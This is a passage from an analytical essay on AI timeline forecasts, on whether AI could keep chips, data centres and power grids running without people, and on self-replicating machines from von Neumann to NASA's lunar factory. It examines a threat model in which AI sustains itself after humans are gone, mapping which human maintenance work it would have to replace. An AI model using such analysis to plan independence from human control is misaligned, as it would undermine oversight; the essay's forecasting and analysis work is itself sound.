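| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 | Automated Coder in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mostly to fast progress in coding. The November change was larger than the table suggests, because SAR is the harder milestone. An SAR must handle all the programming of a frontier project and also match the judgment of a top research team, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), so it can hardly arrive before Automated Coder. Lifland's median for full automation of coding must therefore have moved at least two years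 earlier in under three months.

The group has also moved its dates in the other direction. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Revisions in both directions are a better sign than a date that only moves later, but when revisions are this large, the difference between July and December 2027 means little. In August, Lifland's 80 per cent range for Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

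### What company leaders expect

Sam Altman's statements are hard to test. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that "the takeoff has started". He expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026, which came true, and thought robots that do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. By July 2026 he thought we were in the singularity. On a podcast released on 6 December, however, he described humanity as "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Taken literally, this puts in the future an event that he had earlier thought was under way. He gave no date for it and said he couldn't predict 2029 with confidence. He also called for limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, which would be the kind of slowdown that the AI Futures Project's forecasts exclude.

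Anthropic made a more specific forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. That is close to TED-AI, and only a few months remain. Anthropic's best public model still fell short of the standard for an ordinary Epoch AI employee in November, so the forecast will come true only if there is a very large jump in capability or the company already has a much stronger model that it hasn't released.

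Leaders of AI companies have a financial interest in predicting early dates. Their companies need huge sums for chips and data centres, and investors pay more for a share in a company that seems close to building superintelligence. These leaders also know about unreleased models, so their forecasts are both better informed and more biased than other people's.

### Later dates and lower odds

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studies the same evidence as the AI Futures Project and has generally expected slower progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he thought AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the start of 2028, and that even if it did, it was unlikely to fully automate AI research in the time left. If "unlikely" means less than 50 per cent for each step, the chance of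 both is below 25 per cent. He thought most ways of reaching full automation before 2028 would need a breakthrough that departed from the existing trend.

Greenblatt has since found the models better than he expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI finishing software projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. The results of these projects were easy to check, so they weaken his first doubt much more than his second.

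The METR report also changed forecasts outside the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and would find it surprising, but not shocking, if none existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind two weeks later. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research and contains no evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI. People who expect superintelligence late usually think this second step is the slow one, because AI would need data from fields where experience is hard to collect, so faster automation of AI research gives them no reason to change their minds.

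Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers as productive as they report. He first thought a sevenfold speedup of each researcher could explain METR's result. But if research effort grows with the square root of headcount (a $\lambda$ of 0.5 in the model of research), that speedup is worth as much as having 49 times as many researchers, so the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their colleagues to keep the latest AI, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

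The OpenAI figure probably underestimates AI's total contribution, because the researchers compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI. But that doesn't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 1.3 and 7. Tadepalli suggests that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from more computing power for experiments, which a company should give its researchers as they become more productive. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, forecasts based on a 1.7-fold speedup from AI give dates that are too early.

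*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent reliability, extrapolations of METR's time horizon are 33 times as long as the tasks that AI completes in OpenAI's own research, and 41 times as long as at Google. If AI's performance in real research lagged behind its performance on the tests but improved at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 21 months at METR's recent rate. Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October, which would make the delay longer. But that is a short period, and OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

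### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. A factory owner who bought an electric motor gained little until engineers had redesigned the factory around it. On this view, how fast people and organisations can change will limit AI's effects more than what AI can do in a laboratory.

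The advances of 2026 have not changed their main conclusion. Narayanan (2026) maintained in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July address to machine-learning researchers, that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, perhaps from AI improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no milestone inside a company would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In September Anthropic published a chart showing AI doing a growing share of the company's research tasks. Narayanan replied that automating tasks is different from automating the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. His example was software engineering. AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they release software only moderately faster than before and still need engineers. He expects AI to take over any work that someone can specify as a task, while people keep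 the work between tasks, such as deciding what the tasks should be.

This explains well why benchmark scores run ahead of economic effects. It is weaker as a forecast about AI research, because it assumes that the work between tasks will stay hard for AI. Narayanan allows that AI may soon overcome its present weaknesses in creativity and judgment, but he still has doubts because science as a whole has slowed by most measures even as individual scientists have become more productive. He thinks this could get worse if everyone relies on similar AI models and has similar ideas.

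Kapoor and Narayanan have also started to test AI on open-ended research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected papers written by leading AI agents. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve. If reviewers start accepting the papers, that would be strong evidence against their view.

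Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless expect AI to keep improving quickly. Their position is mainly about Williams's third claim, that the world will transform quickly, and does not rule out a singularity in the plain sense within a few years.

### Doubts about the methods themselves

On Patel's podcast in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, put human-level AI about a decade away. When Patel asked about the bottlenecks for AI agents, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." He also criticized the way companies train AI, partly because reinforcement learning rewards every step that led to a correct answer, including the mistaken ones. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped with the AI 2027 scenario, used his remarks to defend its own slower forecast.

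The coding agents of 2026 work much better than Karpathy's answer suggested, which weakens that part of his case. His complaint about training has held up better. Models have improved most where a computer can check the final answer, as you would expect if the training signal carries little information about the quality of each step.

### Surveys, and a gap of 69 years

In surveys, AI researchers give much later dates, but their answers depend heavily on the question. In 2023, the research project AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Their combined answer was a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Other respondents were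 asked when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, and their combined answer did not reach 50 per cent until 2116.

The dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, even though an occupation consists of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people picture a particular surgeon or teacher, whom they find harder to imagine replacing. Whatever the reason, these researchers evidently don't have one settled date in mind. Their median date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted only a year before, in 2022.

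A more recent panel shows how a question can mislead readers as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first reported a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked experts what share of the panel would later judge that progress had been rapid. An expert who was sure that 23 per cent of panellists would choose "rapid" would answer 23, while seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose it. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out.

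Different groups of forecasters also disagree about what would follow from the same event. METR (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The AI experts thought AI progress would then probably triple in speed. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

### Early predictions

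Confident predictions of when human-level AI will arrive are about as old as the field. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that human-level intelligence needed about ten trillion calculations a second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. They passed it around 2000, but nobody knew how to use it to produce human-level intelligence. Kurzweil's later forecasts were similarly right about hardware but wrong about what would follow from it.

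Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found no support in 2012 for a popular explanation of such errors, which is that forecasters choose dates just within their own lifetimes so that they can hope to benefit. The writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala tested it by comparing 95 dated predictions of human-level AI with the forecasters' life expectancies. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. A date in that range is close enough to interest people, but nobody can check it soon.

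The forecasts of November 2026 don't fit that pattern, because they put an SAR in 2027, about a year away. If it hasn't come by the end of that year, the forecasters will be visibly wrong. The short wait makes them more accountable than Simon was, but it doesn't make their forecasts more likely to be right.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that made the AI Futures Project famous, described month by month how AI could automate its own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were later because the possible dates stretch much further after 2027 than before it. *Introducing AI 2027* gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and other members' medians as the later 2020s or early 2030s. It suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for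 speed.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026, they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and by August their group's range was 70 to 90 per cent. The scenario correctly described AI agents in 2025 as impressive but unreliable, and predicted OpenAI's revenue at the end of that year almost exactly. Its prediction that the Chinese government would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 was wrong.

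That average includes data-centre construction and company revenue, which were close to schedule, and AI's contribution to AI research, which was far behind. By the group's own figures, the extra speed from AI was only 17 per cent of what the scenario implied. Nine months after the February grading, the same group used METR's report to put this contribution five months ahead of the scenario. AI certainly became more useful in the meantime, but part of the change must come from how hard its contribution to research is to measure. That contribution is also what matters most for whether an intelligence explosion is near.

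### Too early or too late?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd found that developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. If Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI within two years slipped in the same proportion, powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031.

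The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. By September it had settled five prominent predictions and found only one correct, which was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and pass-or-fail grading treats a forecast that came true a year late the same as one that never came true. But the failed predictions have something in common, which is clearer when they are compared with the underestimates.

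| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any human work by 1985 | Not true in 2026 | Too early |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI makes radiologists unnecessary by 2021 | Hospitals still employ them | Too early |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Not true at that date | Too early |
| AI 2027: 85 per cent on the SWE-bench Verified coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent | Too early |
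| AI 2027: largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too late |
| Todd, 2025: 97 per cent on the FrontierMath test in 2030 | 94 per cent by September 2026 | Too late |
| AI researchers, 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | 2026 | Too late |

In that survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 28 years earlier. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was also too sceptical. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such advances in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

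Cotra also underestimated progress, as she has admitted. In 2020 she estimated when AI would transform the economy by comparing the computation needed to train AI with the computation in a human brain, and got a median of about 2050. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, explains the error in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. He says that Cotra and Davidson, who built a related model, predicted spending and the price of computing well, but assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the true figure was around 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate gives a 4-fold improvement and the second a 243-fold one. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about one image-recognition task.

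She has since made the same kind of error in a shorter-term forecast. In January 2026 she forecast that METR's 50 per cent time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half that in February, and she soon acknowledged that her forecast was too low.

Forecasters have mostly expected machines that can do everything, and machines that replace people in their jobs, too soon, but since 2025 they have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests with checkable answers. An SAR belongs partly to each group because it needs both coding skill, which has improved faster than most people expected, and the judgment to run a research programme without human help. That is a reason to take 2027 seriously as a possible date, but also to give a substantial chance to the several years after it. TED-AI must also master every other kind of intellectual work, so it is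 closer to the predictions that came too early.

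## What work do people do to keep today's technology running?

An AI that matched the best experts at everything would still run on chips in buildings that people power, cool and repair. The argument that technology could not maintain itself before 2030 starts from this work, most of which happens outside AI companies.

### From quartz to data centre

The silicon in an AI chip starts as quartz. Miners dig it up, and furnace crews heat it with coal or charcoal to drive off the oxygen. Operators at chemical plants convert the crude silicon into a gas, distil it and turn it back into an almost perfectly pure solid. Wafer makers melt this solid in a crucible, slowly pull out a single large crystal, saw it into discs and polish them.

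Wafer makers need the purest quartz mostly for the crucibles that hold molten silicon, although Cotra's outline of the supply chain says it goes into the wafers. Less pure quartz would contaminate the silicon, and each crucible lasts for only one or a few crystals. Much of the world's supply of this quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene shut the mines in September 2024, and one of the two producers needed about two weeks to restart.

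The finished wafers go to a chip factory, or fab, often one owned by TSMC in Taiwan. Over about three months, machines build up the circuits in hundreds of steps. Vehicles on overhead rails carry the wafers between machines, so people rarely handle them. Engineers study the measurements and change a machine's settings when its results drift, and technicians clean chambers and replace worn pumps and valves. The lithography machines that print the finest patterns all come from the Dutch company ASML. They produce light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. The tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, so technicians eventually have to replace the mirror.

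At a packaging plant, workers run the machines that cut each wafer into chips and mount a processor beside stacks of memory. Test engineers remove the defective units, and workers at another factory assemble the good ones into servers, often eight per server. Electricians and pipefitters put the power and cooling into the data centre, and technicians install the servers and connect the cables.

From then on, the servers need repairs. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google handles them, with AI already doing much of the diagnosis and people still doing the physical work. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable units. When monitoring software detects a fault, it takes the machine out of service for tests that last many hours. An AI model then predicts which unit is faulty, and a technician reconnects or replaces it. The tests run again, and if the machine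 keeps failing, expert technicians diagnose it by hand. On machines with graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI chips), the model cut downtime by 18.3 per cent compared with Google's earlier hand-written rules.

Much of the physical repair work is simple. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) compares Meta's own network card with a commercial one. Reseating the card, which means unplugging it and plugging it back in, solved the problem in 63 per cent of attempts with Meta's card and 39 per cent with the other. Fewer than 7 per cent of repairs to either needed a new card. The average repair still took 125 hours for Meta's card and 198 hours for the other. Reseating takes minutes, so nearly all of that time must go on diagnosis, testing and waiting. A fairly crude robot could probably take over jobs like reseating.

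Unusual faults are much harder to fix. In one incident, a software bug stopped about 3 per cent of Meta's cards from starting their servers over the network. Engineers needed three weeks to find the cause, partly because they had no tool for recording network traffic so early in the start-up. The standard way to install the fix required the same network start-up that was failing, so staff installed some fixes by hand. Recovery took six weeks, compared with 10 to 20 weeks for similar bugs in commercial cards.

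### How often AI machines fail

One faulty server can stop an entire AI training job, because thousands of chips work in step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring Meta training job. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster of newer chips and also gives the best-known older figure, from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. The rates below assume eight GPUs per server.

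| Cluster | Number of GPUs | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (published 2024) | 16,384 | 3.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Meta, recurring job (published 2026) | About 32,000 | 2.3 | 2.6 hours |
| Lablup (2025 data) | 504 | 4.9 | 3.2 days |

The three teams counted slightly different things, and Lablup's figure rests on only 17 failures, but newer chips have evidently not solved the problem. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Restarting the whole cluster takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44 per cent of the time for useful work. Their remedy keeps the healthy parts of the cluster running while the affected part restarts, which raises the figure to 80 per cent.

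Software can recover from most of these failures by restarting a server or switching to a spare. But broken servers still need repair, or the spares run out. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) gives figures for a rough estimate of how soon. About 2 per cent of IBM's GPU servers crashed from hardware faults each month, and as many as 5 per cent in the worst case. IBM kept about 10 per cent of its servers as spares. The vendor usually had to fix or replace the crashed machines.

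If nobody repaired anything, the share of servers still working after $t$ months would be $0.98^t$. The spares would run out after five months. Half the servers would have failed after just under three years, and 70 per cent after five years. If 5 per cent of working servers failed each month, the spares would last two months.

People also have to notice some faults. In Meta's recurring job, 37 interruptions came from wrong numbers rather than dead hardware. Investigators traced them to seven servers, and finding a cause took several hours to several days. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, University of Illinois, 2025) reports a memory error that persisted for 17 days because no monitoring was in place to trigger a reset. AI may well take over the work of finding such faults long before robots can replace a circuit board.

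### What would fail first?

If people stopped all this work today, in power stations as well as data centres, servers would break down over months but lose electricity much sooner.

The grid stores little energy, so supply has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls correct small mismatches. Protective devices cut off local faults such as lightning damage, as Practical Engineering's *What Is A Black Start Of The Power Grid?* (2022) explains, but occasionally they behave unexpectedly and a local fault turns into a widespread blackout.

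The most detailed timetable for how long a power grid would run without people comes from *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, in The Straight Dope, a column that answers readers' questions. Its writer, SDStaff Una, draws on months spent in power-station control rooms and on conversations with other specialists. The times are informed guesses for North America.

| Type of power station | Likely time without people | Why it stops |
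|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | Nobody answers critical alarms, which come every 1 to 3 hours, or pushes coal onto the conveyor |
| Gas | 1 to 3 days | Pipelines lose pressure |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A problem comes up that requires an operator |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment breaks |

Una expects the grid to fail faster than most of its power stations, with scattered blackouts after 4 to 6 hours and no power in most of the United States and Canada after 24 hours. Each station that stops puts more strain on the rest. A nuclear station that could run by itself for a week disconnects within seconds if the grid around it collapses, as several did in the blackout of August 2003. That blackout shut down more than 265 power stations within a few hours, even though operators were working to contain it.

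The order is more reliable than the hours. Una wrote when coal supplied about half of US electricity, and it now supplies less than a fifth. Wind and solar farms need no fuel deliveries, and many stations now have better controls. But gas has become the largest source, and gas pipelines partly depend on electrical equipment, so a failure in either system can cause the other to fail.

A data centre could keep running for a while after the grid failed. Batteries power it until diesel generators start, and the generators typically have enough fuel for a day or two. After that, someone has to deliver more. The networks that connect data centres might fail sooner, since the backup batteries at most telecommunications facilities last 4 to 8 hours, according to Practical Engineering (2022). A cooling failure leaves the least time. If the pumps stop while the chips are running, densely packed servers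 overheat within minutes and shut down automatically.

Some of the missing work is mental. An AI with access to the controls could answer alarms and balance supply against demand, which might keep hydroelectric and nuclear stations running much longer than Una's estimates. Una thinks that with enough warning, human operators could split the grid into islands and run nuclear stations for perhaps a year or more before refuelling. An AI might manage something similar until a job required physical work.

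Restarting a grid is harder than keeping it going. Most power stations need outside electricity to start up, so after a complete blackout, operators begin with the few that don't, often hydroelectric ones. They then reconnect lines and customers piece by piece. Crews also have to drive out and repair whatever failed. Without them, damage that normally cuts power for a day would cut it permanently.

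### Machines that run for years without a visit

Some machines last far longer without people than the grid would. In spring 2018 Microsoft lowered a sealed steel tube containing 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, for two years. Only eight servers failed, according to ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years*. Microsoft calculated that this was an eighth of the failure rate of a control group on land. Its engineers suspected that the servers did better because the tube contained nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and because nobody was there to knock into them. If so, people cause some of the faults they repair, and a data centre without them would need somewhat less maintenance.

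AI servers would probably fail more often. Eight times the undersea rate is about 7 per cent in two years, or under 4 per cent a year. IBM's GPU servers crashed at 2 per cent a month, which is more than 20 per cent a year. The two companies may define a failure differently, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold or sixfold difference.

The tube also depended on people throughout. It drew power from the Orkney grid, and Microsoft staff operated it remotely. Specialists needed a full day of unusually calm seas to lower it and another to bring it back up. In a commercial version, failed servers would stay off until staff replaced the whole set about every five years. Xataka On's *Microsoft's Undersea Data Center Has Been a Success* reports that Microsoft has since ended the project.

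Other unattended machines depend on people in similar ways. Many hydroelectric stations have no permanent staff, but controllers run them remotely, and crews visit to inspect turbines, replace bearings and clear debris. No one has physically serviced NASA's Voyager 1 spacecraft since its launch in 1977. Its nuclear power source loses about 4 watts a year, so engineers have had to switch off instruments one by one. When a memory chip failed in late 2023, the spacecraft sent back unreadable data for five months, until engineers on Earth moved the affected code to another part of its memory.

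A data centre in orbit would need much more upkeep than a space probe. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) models one that supplies a megawatt to its computers. Robots would carry out about 400 service operations a year. About 70 of these would deal with parts that had failed or reached the end of their lives, and the rest would be planned upgrades. Rockets would have to bring 5 to 9 tonnes of supplies a year, with a central estimate of 6.6 tonnes, about a tenth of the installation's weight. These figures depend on assumed failure rates, since nobody has built such a data centre. Even if robots did all the servicing, the replacement parts would still come from factories on Earth.

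However long machines run without repair, they aren't maintaining themselves unless they also replace the ones that fail. The undersea servers failed at only about half a per cent a year, but they didn't build replacements, so all of them would eventually have failed. Ageing would also make them fail sooner than the early rate suggests. At a constant half a per cent a year, half the servers would still be working after about 150 years, but no engineer expects a cooling pump or a power supply to last that long.

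### How many people does it take?

Cotra claims on Planned Obsolescence that in every major sector of the economy, removing people has always cut output by 100 per cent and still does. This is too strong if it means that output would stop on the first day, because hydroelectric stations would keep generating for a while. But it is right that output would eventually fall to zero, and most of the electricity supply would probably stop within days.

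Her guess that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI is harder to check, because nobody has mapped the whole chain of work. Employment figures for its main sectors give a rough idea:

- **Chips.** Regional figures from the SEMI Foundation, the workforce arm of the chip industry's trade association, add up to about 2.2 million workers. It expects the industry to need 2.6 million by 2030.
- **Data centres.** The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, forecast nearly 2.3 million staff for 2025, from designers to operators. It made that forecast before the AI boom.
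- **Electricity.** The International Energy Agency, or IEA, counted 76 million energy workers in 2024. Power Peak Digest takes from the same report a figure of 22.6 million for generating, transmitting, distributing and storing electricity.
- **Mining.** Formal jobs number roughly 20 million worldwide.

AI uses only part of what these people produce. The shares in the next table are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

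| Sector | Workers | Assumed share for AI | Workers for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.2 million | One third | 0.7 million |
| Data centres | 2.3 million | One half | 1.2 million |
| Electricity | 22.6 million | 2 per cent | 0.5 million |
| Mining | 20 million | 1 per cent | 0.2 million |
| Total | 47 million | | About 2.5 million |

Cotra's estimate of tens of millions of people is consistent with the total workforce of the four sectors, but the share of their work that supports AI amounts to only a few million workers. The larger figure includes many people whose work AI does not depend on. If keeping AI running were the only goal, the remaining operators could cut off homes and shops and run only the power stations that supply data centres and their suppliers.

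The smaller figure, however, leaves out many workers. The IEA does not count the people who make steel for power stations, for example. The table also omits those who make industrial chemicals and machine tools, drive lorries and grow food for everyone else on the list. And a mine or a power line can't run with 1 or 2 per cent of its crew just because AI uses 1 or 2 per cent of its output. So Cotra's guess is plausible, but so is a total of several million. Even if the true number were only a few hundred thousand, those people would work in hundreds of trades on several continents.

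Much of this work is manual. According to the IEA, more than half of energy workers have applied technical jobs, such as electrician, pipefitter or power-line worker, compared with a quarter in the wider economy. The IEA also finds that current uses of AI do little to reduce the need for people in construction, operations and maintenance. The energy workforce has grown by 5.4 million since 2019, and more than half of the firms, unions and educators in an IEA survey reported critical hiring bottlenecks. Some of the growth comes from building new solar farms and grids, so it doesn't prove that automated maintenance is far off. But energy companies show no sign yet of needing fewer people to keep their equipment running.

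### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A headcount doesn't show that some workers may be very hard to replace. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, or skill that isn't written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

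Cotra gives two reasons to think AI could get around this. Automating such jobs is profitable, so companies would already have used reinforcement learning to train AI to do them. AI might also become intelligent enough to read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Google's repair model is a small example of the training Cotra has in mind. It learned some of what skilled technicians know from records of past repairs and from cases in which experts had marked the faulty parts. The expert examples take many months to collect for each type of machine, and a model trained from scratch on one type can need more than a year of data. Reusing what the model learned from older machines makes it ready up to four months sooner. If fabs are similar, AI can learn much of their tacit knowledge, but only while experts are still there to supply the examples.

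Lee is less sure that the profits are large. He expects that fabs have already automated most of their routine work, and that the remaining workers are there, often on night shifts, to fix machines that go wrong. Replacing them would save wages but might not produce more chips. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more fabs, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. TSMC's experience in Arizona supports her on this point. In 2023 it delayed its first fab there because it could not find enough workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. The fab was producing advanced chips within about two years, so experts who are on site can pass on tacit knowledge much faster than in Lee's example.

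Without teachers, the speed of learning depends on how soon each trial gives a result. A wafer spends about three months in a fab, so an error in an early step may go unnoticed for months. Engineers get results sooner by testing short sequences of steps, and an AI could run many such tests at once and might learn more from each. That could plausibly turn Lee's decades into years. But in Cotra's own test, every human dies suddenly. If the grid failed within days, the AIs would not have years to learn, so they would need the knowledge, and machines able to act on it, before the humans died.

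## Can machines make and repair all the machines they depend on?

An AI that had learned everything the world's technicians know would still need machines to do their work, and other machines to build and repair those machines. In principle, a machine can make a complete copy of itself, but nobody has yet built one that does so from raw materials. The most automated factories and mines still need people.

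### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Two old objections suggest that machines cannot reproduce. The first is that machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves. A car factory, for example, makes cars that could not build a car factory. The second is that a machine seems to need a complete description of itself to copy itself. If that description is part of the machine, it has to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

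Von Neumann, whose talk of a singularity Ulam recorded, answered both objections in a 1948 lecture, published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951). His machine, $D$, has three parts:

- a constructor, $A$, which builds any machine from a description of it
- a copier, $B$, which duplicates any description
- a controller, $C$, which tells the other two when to act

An engineer writes a description of $D$, called $I_D$, and inserts it into $D$. The controller has the constructor read $I_D$ and build a second $D$ from loose parts. It then has the copier duplicate $I_D$, puts the duplicate into the second $D$ and releases the new machine. The offspring is $D$ plus $I_D$, exactly like its parent.

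There is no endless regress, because $I_D$ describes $D$ and not itself. The machine uses the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as a text to copy. The same trick works in English, where anyone who obeys the following instruction will reproduce it in full: Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

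Living cells also use their genes in both ways, and von Neumann compared his description to a gene five years before biologists worked out the structure of DNA. As for the objection about simplicity, the constructor can build something more complex than itself if it has a long enough description. Von Neumann thought machines below some minimum level of complexity could make only simpler ones, but machines above it could reproduce or even make more complex ones. If the description also covers another machine, $F$, each parent makes an $F$ along with its offspring, so a self-reproducing machine can also do useful work.

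The proof leaves out most of the engineering. Von Neumann's machine floats in a reservoir of about a dozen kinds of ready-made parts. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, points out that the design also does not account for fuel and that the machine cannot maintain itself, so damage from outside could easily stop it. Von Neumann knew that the choice of parts could make the problem trivial. For example, a robot could easily "reproduce" if it only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise complete copy of itself.

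Machines that repair other machines can also fail. Von Neumann noted that a second machine can monitor the first and correct its errors, but then nothing checks the second, and adding a third leaves the third unchecked. Machines can avoid this by repairing each other. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a scheme by the researcher Richard Laing in which a machine has two parts, each able to inspect and rebuild the other. If each part is broken 1 per cent of the time and they fail independently, both are broken at once only 0.01 per cent of the time. A large fleet of robots could be even less likely to fail completely, as long as it had spare parts and a single fault didn't disable every robot.

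### NASA's factory on the Moon

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a factory that would copy itself using lunar soil instead of the ready-made parts von Neumann had assumed. A NASA-sponsored team designed it in the summer of 1980. A rocket would deliver a "seed" of 100 tonnes, roughly what four Apollo missions could land. Over a year, robots would unpack it into a circular factory 120 metres across. Mining robots would dig soil, a chemical plant would separate it into elements, and other machines would cast and cut parts for robots to assemble. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts. The factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year, enough for one copy of itself.

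If each factory built one copy a year, there would be 512 factories after ten working years. If the factories instead worked together on each new copy, so that $N$ factories finished the next one in $1/N$ of a year, their number would grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of doubling, and would pass 12,000 in the same time. In the team's table, ten working years take twenty calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle during the two-week lunar night.

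The 100-tonne figure was a working assumption. The team's estimates for each subsystem added up to a mass of 63 to 146 tonnes and a power requirement of 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts. A full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card.

The study's most useful idea is closure, the share of its own needs that a machine system can supply. The team distinguished three kinds:

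- **Matter.** The system must be able to obtain every material and make every part.
- **Energy.** It must generate enough power, in the right form.
- **Information.** It must control all the work without outside help.

Besides being able to make every part, the factory must make enough of each, fast enough to keep up with its growth. *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that closure must include both the parts and the tools that make them.

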